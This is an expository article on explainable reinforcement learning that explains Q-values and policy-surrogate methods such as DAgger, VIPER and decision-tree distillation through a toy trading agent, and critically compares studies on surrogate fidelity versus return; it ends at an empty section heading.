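# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through policy surrogates, action attribution and reward decomposition

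## What is there to explain in an agent trained by reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Training shifts the agent towards actions that bring higher total reward. Engineers have trained agents this way to beat professionals at Go, steer the plasma in experimental fusion reactors and trade shares. The rule an agent learns for choosing actions is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to give people a usable account of that rule and the decisions it produces. The field is young, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250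 papers.

### The parts of the problem

Researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives a state, which is the information it uses to choose an action. After the agent acts, the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The policy π is the agent's rule for acting, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

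Take a small trading agent. At each step it may buy one unit of an asset, hold, or sell one unit. Its state has three entries. Order-book imbalance measures how far the waiting orders to buy outweigh the waiting orders to sell, volatility measures how much the price has been moving about, and inventory is the number of units the agent already owns. Its reward at each step is

reward = price gain + liquidity rebate − fee − inventory-risk penalty

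The price gain is the change in the value of the agent's holdings. Some exchanges pay a rebate to traders who leave orders waiting for others to trade against, and trading also costs fees. The designer adds the penalty, which grows with the inventory because a large position loses more when the price moves against it.

A single reward is a poor guide to a good action, since a purchase now may pay off only ten steps later. What the agent learns to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

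Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it arrives on the next step and counts as 0.73 if it arrives three steps after that.

The state value, V(s), is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is its expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). In the chess analogy from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), V is the value of a position given how the player usually plays, Q is its value if the player first makes a particular candidate move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

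In one state, the trading agent's Q-values are 1.8 for buy, 1.0 for hold and −1.7 for sell. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it buys, and V is also 1.8. The advantages are therefore 0 for buy, −0.8 for hold and −3.5 for sell. If the agent still experimented, buying with probability 0.7, holding with 0.2 and selling with 0.1, the same Q-values would give V = 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−1.7) = 1.29. Buying would then have an advantage of 0.51.

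Q-learning, a long-established way to obtain such numbers, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Over many steps, the rule passes credit from a reward back to the actions that led to it. An important action may therefore have no positive reward of its own, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. It also means that the agent finishes training with a ranking of actions but no record of how the ranking arose.

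### Why nobody can read the policy

With few states and actions, the Q-values fit in a table, and a user can look up a state's row to see which action has the highest value and by how much. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives this as a simple example of a policy that people can understand directly. If each of the trading agent's three inputs is divided into ten bands, the table has 1,000 rows and three columns, which a person can still read, though it is tedious.

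Research agents have too many possible states and actions for a table of Q-values. Portelli (2026), in *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, a master's thesis at the University of Malta, trained agents whose state lists cash, holdings, prices and technical indicators for thirty stocks, and whose action is thirty numbers, one per stock. A neural network instead computes the Q-values, or the action itself, from the state through layers of weights. Each weight affects the output for many states, and no weight stands for a rule. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, judge it intractable to explain an entire network by explaining its parameters one by one.

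The table also leaves part of the agent's choice unexplained, even if we can read every entry. In the row for the state above, the value of buying is 0.8 higher than the value of holding. The row doesn't show whether that difference comes from an expected price rise or from the rebate, or which input would have to change for the agent to hold instead.

### Why explanations made for classifiers fall short

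Many of the best-known explanation methods were first developed for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign inputs to categories. From the outside, a policy looks much the same because it also takes in features and returns one output. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) accept that tools such as SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features, transfer easily to an agent's choice of action, but they object to what the resulting explanation leaves out.

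The trading agent's purchase raises its inventory, which is an input to its next decision, whereas a bank's model that rejects one loan application does not change the next application by doing so. The purchase also has no label to check it against. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) contrasts a classifier, which aims at the right answer, with an agent, which maximises a reward that stands for a goal, and argues that an explanation has to take the goal into account. Suppose the trading agent has a large inventory and sells at a loss. A feature score may correctly identify inventory as the input that mattered, but the sale is sensible because it avoids a run of penalties over the following steps, and those penalties are not among the inputs.

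Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the same thing with a grid in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, while squares of ice carry a small chance of a large penalty. The agent may step right because it picked up the blue key some moves ago, or because the blue lock lies several moves ahead. It may also do so because its reward makes speed worth the risk of the ice.

Past events can affect a policy without memory only through what the present state records, such as the key in hand or the units in inventory. Expected future payoffs affect it through training, which has already adjusted the weights to reflect them. A complete and correct account of how the network responds to its inputs can therefore still omit the reason for the response. This is the strongest reason to want explanations designed for agents, and it applies even to the simplest agents.

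### State, action and reward

Portelli divides the methods into three levels. State-level methods work on any model and score the inputs it responds to. The action level includes policy surrogates, which are simple models trained to imitate the policy, and action attribution, which traces the agent's choice of action to the inputs that influenced it. The reward level includes reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into named parts. Unlike state-level methods, methods at the action and reward levels require an agent with a policy and a reward.

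Action attribution is hard to place in this scheme because it uses state-level methods. SHAP works at both levels, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral baseline. The two levels differ in what they explain. Suppose a rise in volatility lowers the Q-values of all three trading actions by 0.5. A state-level explanation of those Q-values will list volatility as an important input because the network responds strongly to it. An explanation of why the agent bought instead of holding should give that rise no weight, because the gap between the two actions' Q-values is still 0.8.

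Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), the outcome (for example, the return that follows) and the prediction (an estimate of that return). Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, can divide any of these among the inputs, with different results. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argue that earlier work often left unclear which of the three its scores described, and did not explain outcomes. The term "reward" is also ambiguous. In Portelli's framework, the layer called reward attribution fits realised portfolio returns to feature scores after the event, which is different from splitting a Q-value into parts.

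Other authors divide the field differently, and Saulières states that it has no agreed taxonomy. He classifies methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or one action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) groups them into feature importance, the learning process and decision process, and long-term behaviour at the policy level. The same three methods fall into different categories under these schemes.

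| Method | Portelli | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy surrogate | Action level | Feature importance | Policy |
| Action attribution | Action level | Feature importance | Action |
| Reward decomposition | Reward level | Learning process and decision process | Action |

Taxonomies place reward decomposition in different categories because it uses the reward to explain a single choice, so it can be filed under explanations of the reward or of the action. Surrogates are also classified differently, for a similar reason. Saulières classes them by their main product, a readable policy, but that policy can then explain any single action. Qing and colleagues complain that the categories of Milani and colleagues overlap, since a policy written as a program belongs under both feature importance and policy level. Surveys also use the same names for different things. In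 *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), a "state-level" method finds the critical moments in a run, which has little to do with scoring inputs.

These disputes are mostly about classification, but counting papers by what they explain shows where the effort has gone. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys and found 192 papers on explaining policies, 105 on explaining actions and three on explaining what the agent is optimising. Very few papers explain the agent's objective, although the count of three understates the work that uses rewards, because reward decomposition is counted among the 105.

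### Scope and timing

Two further distinctions apply at every level. A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the whole policy. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained, opaque agent. An agent that is interpretable by design needs no such method, because its policy has a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree.

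A policy surrogate is global and post-hoc, though the path through it for one state also gives a local explanation. Action attribution is local and usually post-hoc. Reward decomposition is also local, but it is neither clearly post-hoc nor clearly intrinsically interpretable. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the designer splits the reward before the agent starts learning, but the networks that learn the separate Q-values can still be as opaque as any other.

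We may also need to explain a pattern of decisions, which is more than one decision but less than the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for one request in ten. The song's frequency needs explaining, even though no single choice of it does, and a breakdown of everything else the recommender does would only get in the way. Market misconduct can similarly lie in a pattern of orders rather than in any one order.

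### One purchase

The trading agent chose to buy, an action with a Q-value of 1.8. The question "Why did it buy?" is incomplete until an alternative is specified. Rachum and colleagues note from research on explanation that people rarely want to know only why something happened; they want to know why it happened rather than something else, and the answer depends on the alternative. The Q-value of buying was 0.8 higher than that of holding and 3.5 higher than that of selling, and the reasons for the two gaps may differ.

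The agent's alternative to buying is holding. A policy surrogate explains the choice with a short rule about imbalance, volatility and inventory that leads to "buy" in this state and also matches the agent's choices in other states. Action attribution estimates how much each of the three inputs contributed to the preference for buying over holding. Reward decomposition splits the 0.8 into what the agent expects to gain from the price and the rebate and what it expects to lose to fees and inventory risk.

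## How can a simple model stand in for a trained policy?

To build a policy surrogate, researchers run the trained agent, record the action it takes in each state, and fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to the record. This is called distillation. For the trading agent, the resulting rule might be to buy if order-book imbalance is above 0.2 and inventory is below three units, sell if imbalance is below −0.2, and otherwise hold. Anyone can follow that rule, and if it gives the same actions as the network, reading it is a fair substitute for reading the weights. But a model small enough to read will usually get some decisions wrong. Much of the research therefore concerns which states to record and which mistakes do the least harm.

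### Behavioural cloning and its errors

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the record as ordinary labelled data. The states are the inputs and the agent's actions are the labels. A standard learning algorithm then searches a class of simple models for the one with the lowest rate of disagreement:

ε = probability that π̂(s) ≠ π\*(s), over the states s that the agent visits

Here π\* is the agent's policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity on those states is 1 − ε.

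However, ε covers only states the agent visits. Once the surrogate acts for itself, its own actions determine which states it reaches. If the trading agent never holds more than three units, the record contains no state with an inventory of five. A surrogate that buys a few units too many will reach such a state, and if it has learned to buy whenever imbalance is high, it may keep buying where the agent would have sold.

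Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how fast a surrogate's errors can add up. At each of T steps, the surrogate has a chance of about ε of making a mistake that takes it to unfamiliar states, where it may be wrong on every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε instead of Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the upper bound is 10 mistakes per run instead of 0.1.

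More data of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a linear controller learned to steer a kart in a racing game from a human driver's laps. The kart kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the researchers added, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In the paper's Super Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

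The worst case is more severe for an agent that chooses a quantity, such as how many units to buy, than for one that picks from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of a class of simple cloning methods can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### DAgger: labelling the states the surrogate reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A cloned surrogate runs in the environment, and the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state the surrogate visits. The researcher adds these state-action pairs to the existing data, trains a new surrogate on the full set, and repeats the cycle, then keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. If the trading surrogate strays to an inventory of five, the next training set pairs that state with the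 original policy's action, which is to sell.

On the kart track, Ross and colleagues added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples, in each round. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. In the Mario game, stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and the DAgger controller travelled about 3,000 units on average. The controller had learned to free itself from obstacles because it had got stuck during training.

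DAgger suits distillation better than it suits learning from people, because a network can label as many states as needed, while a human driver tires of labelling thousands of odd situations. The method needs a live environment or a simulator in which the surrogate can make mistakes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) collects similar data with less effort by adding random noise to the agent's actions while recording, which pushes the agent into near-failure states and captures how it recovers.

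DAgger guarantees that the surrogate's total reward falls short of the original policy's by at most about uTε. The error rate ε now covers states that the surrogates themselves visit, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows with T rather than T². But u can be as large as T. In the cart-pole task, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright, one bad push can make the pole fall and forfeit all later reward.

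A policy surrogate will have some error however it is trained, because it is meant to be simpler than the original policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes misspecification error, which arises when the learner's class of models does not contain the expert's policy, from errors caused by too few demonstrations or a poor search. Much of the theory of imitation assumes that misspecification error is absent. No amount of computation removes it from a surrogate, but a designer can still choose where the errors fall.

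### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake would cost

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although a trained agent often comes with Q-values that reveal how much each one matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used those values in an algorithm called VIPER, which produces decision trees. It works as follows:

1. Run the current surrogate for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round, run the agent itself.
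2. Label each state with the action the agent would take there.
3. Add these pairs to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, picking each state with probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), the gap between the state's value and the Q-value of its worst action.
5. Fit a decision tree to the new set with CART, a standard algorithm that splits the data on one feature at a time.
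6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that does best in validation.

In the trading agent's state from the previous section, the Q-values are 1.8 for buy, 1.0 for hold and −1.7 for sell, so w = 1.8 − (−1.7) = 3.5. In a quiet market they might be 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, which gives w = 0.03. VIPER would draw the first state about 117 times as often as the second.

The weight w is deliberately pessimistic. A tree that holds instead of buying in the first state loses only 0.8, but w is the loss from the worst possible action. The weight therefore depends only on the state, so an off-the-shelf tree learner can use it unmodified. For agents that learn action probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of each action's probability. This measures how strongly the policy prefers one action to another, which may not track how much return is at stake.

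An exact identity justifies the method. The return a surrogate loses, compared with the agent, equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)) over the steps of the surrogate's own run, where V and Q are the agent's. Suppose a wrong action loses 0.01 in 98 of a run's 100 decisions and 5 in the other two. A surrogate that errs only on those two decisions has a fidelity of 98% and loses 10, while one that errs on 40 of the others has a fidelity of 60% and loses 0.4. If these losses are also the sampling weights, the two high-loss states make up about 91% of the resampled training set (10 out of 10.98), so a tree learner that only counts errors will fit them first.

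From the identity, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound on performance:

return of the agent − return of the surrogate ≤ T ε_w + Õ(1)

The quantity ε_w is the lowest average weighted error that any model in the chosen class achieves on the collected states, and Õ(1) is a term that grows at most logarithmically. The factor u from DAgger's bound no longer appears. Serious mistakes are instead counted in ε_w, so a surrogate that is accurate in the critical states avoids the penalty. The proof requires a convex training loss, which decision trees lack. VIPER therefore uses the reasoning behind the bound, but the guarantee does not apply to trees, and the evidence for using them is experimental.

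An example in the same work shows that a surrogate can agree with an agent on most moves and still earn no reward. The agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The far right end gives slightly less reward than a side exit near the left end, so the agent goes left and takes the exit. Suppose each route is ten moves long, with a reward of 30 at the exit and 29.5 at the right end. A surrogate that always moves left agrees with the agent on nine of its ten moves but passes the exit and earns nothing, while one that always moves right agrees on one move in ten and earns 29.5. An algorithm that minimises disagreement picks the always-left surrogate, and one that minimises VIPER's loss picks the always-right surrogate. The always-right surrogate is the better policy to use, but it would be a false description of an agent that goes left.

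### How large the trees are, and what can be proved about them

Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees for tasks that varied widely in difficulty, including the video game Atari Pong, a simplified version called toy Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
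| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

To get a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. To score 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. VIPER's tree for a perfect score was thus six times as large as its tree for a score of 20, which suggests that someone who wants a readable account of the policy should accept the lower score.

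The three-node tree has one test and two outcomes, so a person can understand it at a glance. That isn't possible with 769 or 9,757 nodes, even though the half-cheetah tree keeps 96% of the network's return. A reader can still follow a large tree's path to any one decision. The Atari network takes raw images as input, while its tree takes seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. The tree can therefore describe when the network moves the paddle, but not how the network finds the ball.

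Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In toy Pong, a tree divides the possible states into regions with one action in each, and the ball moves in straight lines. They could therefore express whether the paddle can ever miss as a large formula of linear inequalities, which a program called a solver can check for every starting position in the upper half of the screen.

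The toy Pong tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth, and the ball gets past. The researchers found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle slightly. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. This is an unusually clear example of why a readable policy is useful, since the researchers could find the fault, locate the branch responsible and correct it by hand.

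The proof applies only to the tree. The original network did not fail in the case the solver found, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network, which makes the tree the policy itself and no longer an explanation of one.

Later work has applied the same approach to groups of agents. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *MAVIPER* that trees trained separately for each member of a team do not reliably reproduce coordinated behaviour. Their method grows the trees together, level by level, and discards training examples on which too few of the other agents' trees are likely to be right. The agents coordinated better in three simulated environments, with trees at most six levels deep. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026)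 uses far larger trees, which are meant to be checked by machine. They have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. At that size, human readers must rely on summaries, such as the finding that 18% of the splits test the distance to the nearest target.

### EXPLAIN: distillation from a fixed record

DAgger and VIPER both need to run the surrogate and consult the agent repeatedly. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents EXPLAIN, an algorithm designed to avoid this by collecting one dataset of the agent's runs and never returning to the environment. Each entry contains a state, the action taken and the Q-values of all available actions. The surrogate is a softmax regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs and converts the scores into probabilities.

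Training raises the following objective:

expected advantage − η × (squared difference between the two policies' probabilities)

The expected advantage is the average of the agent's advantages over the recorded states and the actions the surrogate would take. For an agent that always takes its best action, it is at most zero, and it falls as the surrogate gives more probability to actions with large negative advantages. The squared difference penalises every departure from the agent's probabilities, regardless of how much that departure affects the return, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

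Improving one term can worsen the other. The trading agent buys with certainty, and its advantages are 0 for buy, −0.8 for hold and −3.5 for sell. A surrogate that buys with probability 0.7, holds with 0.2 and sells with 0.1 has an expected advantage of −0.51 and a squared difference of 0.14. If it never sells and holds with probability 0.3 instead, its expected advantage improves to −0.24, but its squared difference worsens to 0.18. At η = 0.01, a value Dispoto and colleagues used, the improvement in advantage easily outweighs the larger squared difference. The imitation term is meant to prevent the outcome in the left-and-right example, where a surrogate earns well by acting differently from the agent. Dispoto and colleagues state that they want a linear policy as similar as possible to the agent's, rather than the best linear policy.

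The objective comes from a lower bound on the surrogate's return relative to the agent's. The bound multiplies the dissimilarity penalty by γ / (2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this coefficient is 495,000, so the bound guarantees very little unless the two policies are almost identical in every state. The experiments on standard control tasks set η to 0.01 or 0.001. The bound therefore explains the form of the objective but gives no practical guarantee for a particular surrogate. Training on the fixed record also keeps the weakness of behavioural cloning, because the record contains only states that the agent visited.

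The advantage term helped only in some tasks. In a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of them designed to have equivalent effects, plain cloning came close to the agent's return. Adding the advantages raised the average return and made it less variable, since they show which actions are interchangeable. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, small errors did little damage and plain cloning was enough.

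The main experiment concerned trading. The agent saw recorded data from a limit order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at each price, including times, prices and volumes. At each step it could hold one unit, hold nothing, or sell one unit short, which pays off if the price falls. Its Q-values came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and a standard measure of feature importance rated most of the inputs as important. The linear surrogate gave a much simpler picture. Its large weights fell on two inputs, the number of units that buyers were bidding for at the best price and the number that sellers were offering at theirs. The weights were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, which amounts to a rule:

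- go long if the bid size is greater than the ask size
- go short if the bid size is less than the ask size

The rule makes economic sense, because eager buyers tend to queue up before a price rise. Dispoto and colleagues compared the surrogate's profit with the agent's over six repetitions and judged the surrogate's satisfactory. They did not report how often the rule and the agent chose the same action, so the other inputs may have changed many decisions without changing the profit much.

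The experiment also left out transaction costs, which limits what it shows about real trading. The reward was the position multiplied by the next change in price. Suppose the rule gains 0.2 cents per step on average and switches sides every three steps. It earns 0.6 cents between switches, and each switch trades two units, so a cost of 0.3 cents per unit would wipe out the profit. An agent that pays to trade also has reason to consider its current position and to hold it through brief reversals, but the rule does neither. Without costs, one action has no effect on the next decision, so the researchers ran only the first iteration of the agent's learning algorithm, which estimates the immediate reward. They in effect distilled a forecast of the next price move. The result is encouraging evidence that a surrogate can find a simple signal among many inputs, but the experiment did not test the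 long-term reasoning that makes agents hard to explain. Portelli also fitted trees to the thirty-stock trading agents in the thesis.

### Lines, slanted splits, rules, programs and regions

A linear surrogate has one weight per input for each action, so it is easy to read but poor at expressing conditions. If the trading agent responds to imbalance only when volatility is low, a single weight on imbalance cannot capture that, but a decision tree can by testing both volatility and imbalance. *ReShap* (2026) fits a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the same agents, so that readers can compare their fidelity.

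Ordinary trees are also poorly suited to rules that combine inputs. Suppose the agent buys when imbalance exceeds one tenth of its inventory. The boundary between buying and holding is then a slanted line, which a tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate with a staircase of many small splits. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of inputs, so it needs only one split. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) combined oblique trees with a procedure much like DAgger and solved a lunar-landing task with a tree of depth two. The task has eight inputs, so the tree's three splits, each with eight weights and a threshold, contain 27 numbers. The researchers acknowledge that oblique splits are harder to interpret.

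*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* gets slanted boundaries in a more readable way. It adds one input that combines the current error with the error's rate of change, as engineers do in a classical controller. An ordinary tree can then split on that combination in a single test, and a depth of seven was enough. The method requires someone to know the right combination beforehand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead starts with a large distilled tree and removes parts of it step by step. It measures the reward after each cut, so a user can see how much reward is lost as the tree gets simpler.

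Logical rules can be closer to the way people describe behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' runs and used a program to search for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the actions. Under one rule, a robot in a simulated warehouse moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north. The rules can use only concepts that the researchers define in advance, such as "shelf to the north". They accounted for only about 8% of the warehouse agents' actions early in training and almost 30% at the end. Even these figures are generous, because they count the times a rule fits the action taken but don't penalise rules that also recommend actions the agent did not take.

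In a driving task, Veronese and colleagues' surrogate captured speeding up and slowing down well, but not keeping a constant speed, which the agent did in many unrelated situations. A trading agent's decisions to hold could be similarly hard to capture, since it may hold because it has no signal or because its inventory is already full.

A program can express still more, including arithmetic and memory of past inputs. In the best-known method, a trained network guides a search through programs built from a fixed set of operators, and the resulting programs resemble the controllers that engineers write by hand. The evidence for this method is weaker than the evidence for trees. Engelhardt and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on control tasks, and Bastani and colleagues noted that its programs did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole.

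*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* divides the states into regions and fits a separate linear function to each, rather than fitting one model to the whole policy. Each region has a reference point, and a state belongs to the region whose point is nearest. The algorithm starts with one region and fits its function to the agent's recorded actions. It then finds states that are far from the reference point and where the agent's value network, or critic, gives the function's action a low Q-value. It groups these states into clusters, makes the centre of each cluster a new reference point, and refits all the functions.

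The three-region policy for the car in the valley is short enough to check by hand. In the middle region, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. When the car is at rest at x = −0.573, the force is −0.51, which pushes it left. When it is moving right at 0.03 at the same position, the force is 0.69, which pushes it right. The car therefore backs up the left slope first and then accelerates in the direction it is already moving. In the region nearest the goal, the force is always 1.

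The researchers compared this method with a version that places new regions at random, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The number of linear functions is in brackets.

| Task | Network's return | Return with critic | Return with random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| Car in a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
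| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

The critic mostly reduces the number of regions and does little to improve the return, except on the walker. One reason may be that *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* adds regions where Q-values are low, whereas VIPER uses the difference in value between good and bad actions in a state. A state can have a low Q-value because the agent will do badly whatever action it takes, and a new region there doesn't help.

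On the walker, the surrogate lost more than a quarter of the return and was still far too large to read. The walker has 24 inputs and four outputs, so each linear function contains 100 numbers, and 117 functions contain almost 12,000. The researchers concede that the boundaries between regions are another obstacle. A rule in a tree can have a simple condition, such as inventory being above three, but here a rule applies when a state is nearer to one reference point than to all the others, which nobody can picture in 24 dimensions.

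## When does a surrogate misdescribe the agent?

A surrogate can choose the same actions as the agent, earn the same return, or be simple enough to read. Doing one of these does not guarantee the others, and which matters most depends on what the surrogate is for. It needs to match the agent's actions if it is used to predict them, and to earn as much return if it is used to replace the agent.

A surrogate misdescribes the agent when its rule leads a reader to expect an action that the agent would not take. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate and the agent choose the same action, but a high score can be easy to get. Suppose the trading agent holds on 90% of steps and buys or sells on the rest. A surrogate that always holds has a fidelity of 90%, yet it is wrong about every trade. A fidelity score therefore means little until we compare it with the score of a surrogate that always picks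 the agent's most frequent action.

### High agreement and poor play

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found that agreement and return can move in opposite directions. They extended SILVER, a method for tasks with two actions, to agents that play Atari games from screen images. A neural network first condenses the images into 16 numbers, or features. The method then works as follows:

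1. Run the agent for 1,000 episodes and calculate the Shapley value of each feature in each state, which measures how much the feature contributed to the agent's choice.
2. Sort the states into clusters with similar Shapley values, with as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the state that is most nearly halfway between their centres.
4. Look up the action that the agent takes in that state.
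5. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to these states and actions.

States between two clusters should lie where the agent switches from one action to another. With one example per pair of clusters, each surrogate learned from only 36 examples in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, or 153 in Road Runner, which has 18.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with the agent on 82.9% of decisions but played much worse. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed on only 54.7% of decisions but scored slightly higher than the agent.

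The likely reason is that some disagreements lower the score more than others, which is the problem VIPER's weights address. A wrong turn in Ms. Pac-Man matters little in an empty corridor but can be fatal next to a ghost. Road Runner's 18 actions combine moving, jumping, ducking and firing, and in many states several of them probably have the same effect. The Road Runner tree therefore plays well but describes the agent poorly, since a reader who used it to predict the agent's actions would be wrong almost half the time.

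### ReShap

*ReShap* continues this work but drops the clusters and the halfway states. It trains each surrogate on every state the agent visited in 1,000 episodes, which makes it a form of behavioural cloning. It still uses Shapley values, but only to describe which features mattered. The experiments used three standard training algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) and added a lunar-landing task. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

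| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

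Linear regression did badly because it treats the action number as a quantity. In the landing task, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. Where the agent fires left and right about equally often, the average is about 2, so the surrogate fires the main engine.

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action at every step. The tree for the Ms. Pac-Man agent is a single leaf that covers all 173,506 recorded states. *ReShap* calls these cases uninformative, which is true for comparing surrogates, but the single leaf still explains the agent well because it shows that the agent ignores the screen.

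For the DQN lander, the tree agreed with the agent on 78.0% of states but earned less than half the agent's return. Logistic regression agreed on 73.0% and earned almost twice the agent's return. *ReShap* responds to such results by making return its main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This priority is sensible when choosing a replacement for the agent but wrong when choosing an explanation of it, because anyone who read the logistic surrogate would think the agent lands much better than it does and would not find out why it lands badly.

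*ReShap* also reports a study with 50 people. They saw four Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the agent would have chosen a different one. The study therefore tests whether people can follow a tree, but not whether the tree helps them predict the agent.

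It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which matches the tree in Qian and Zhao, who ran the same kind of study with 30 people. The new tree instead starts with features 13, 7 and 11 and compares them with 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The conclusion that the new surrogates preserve people's comprehension and trust therefore has little support.

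### What a reader can take in

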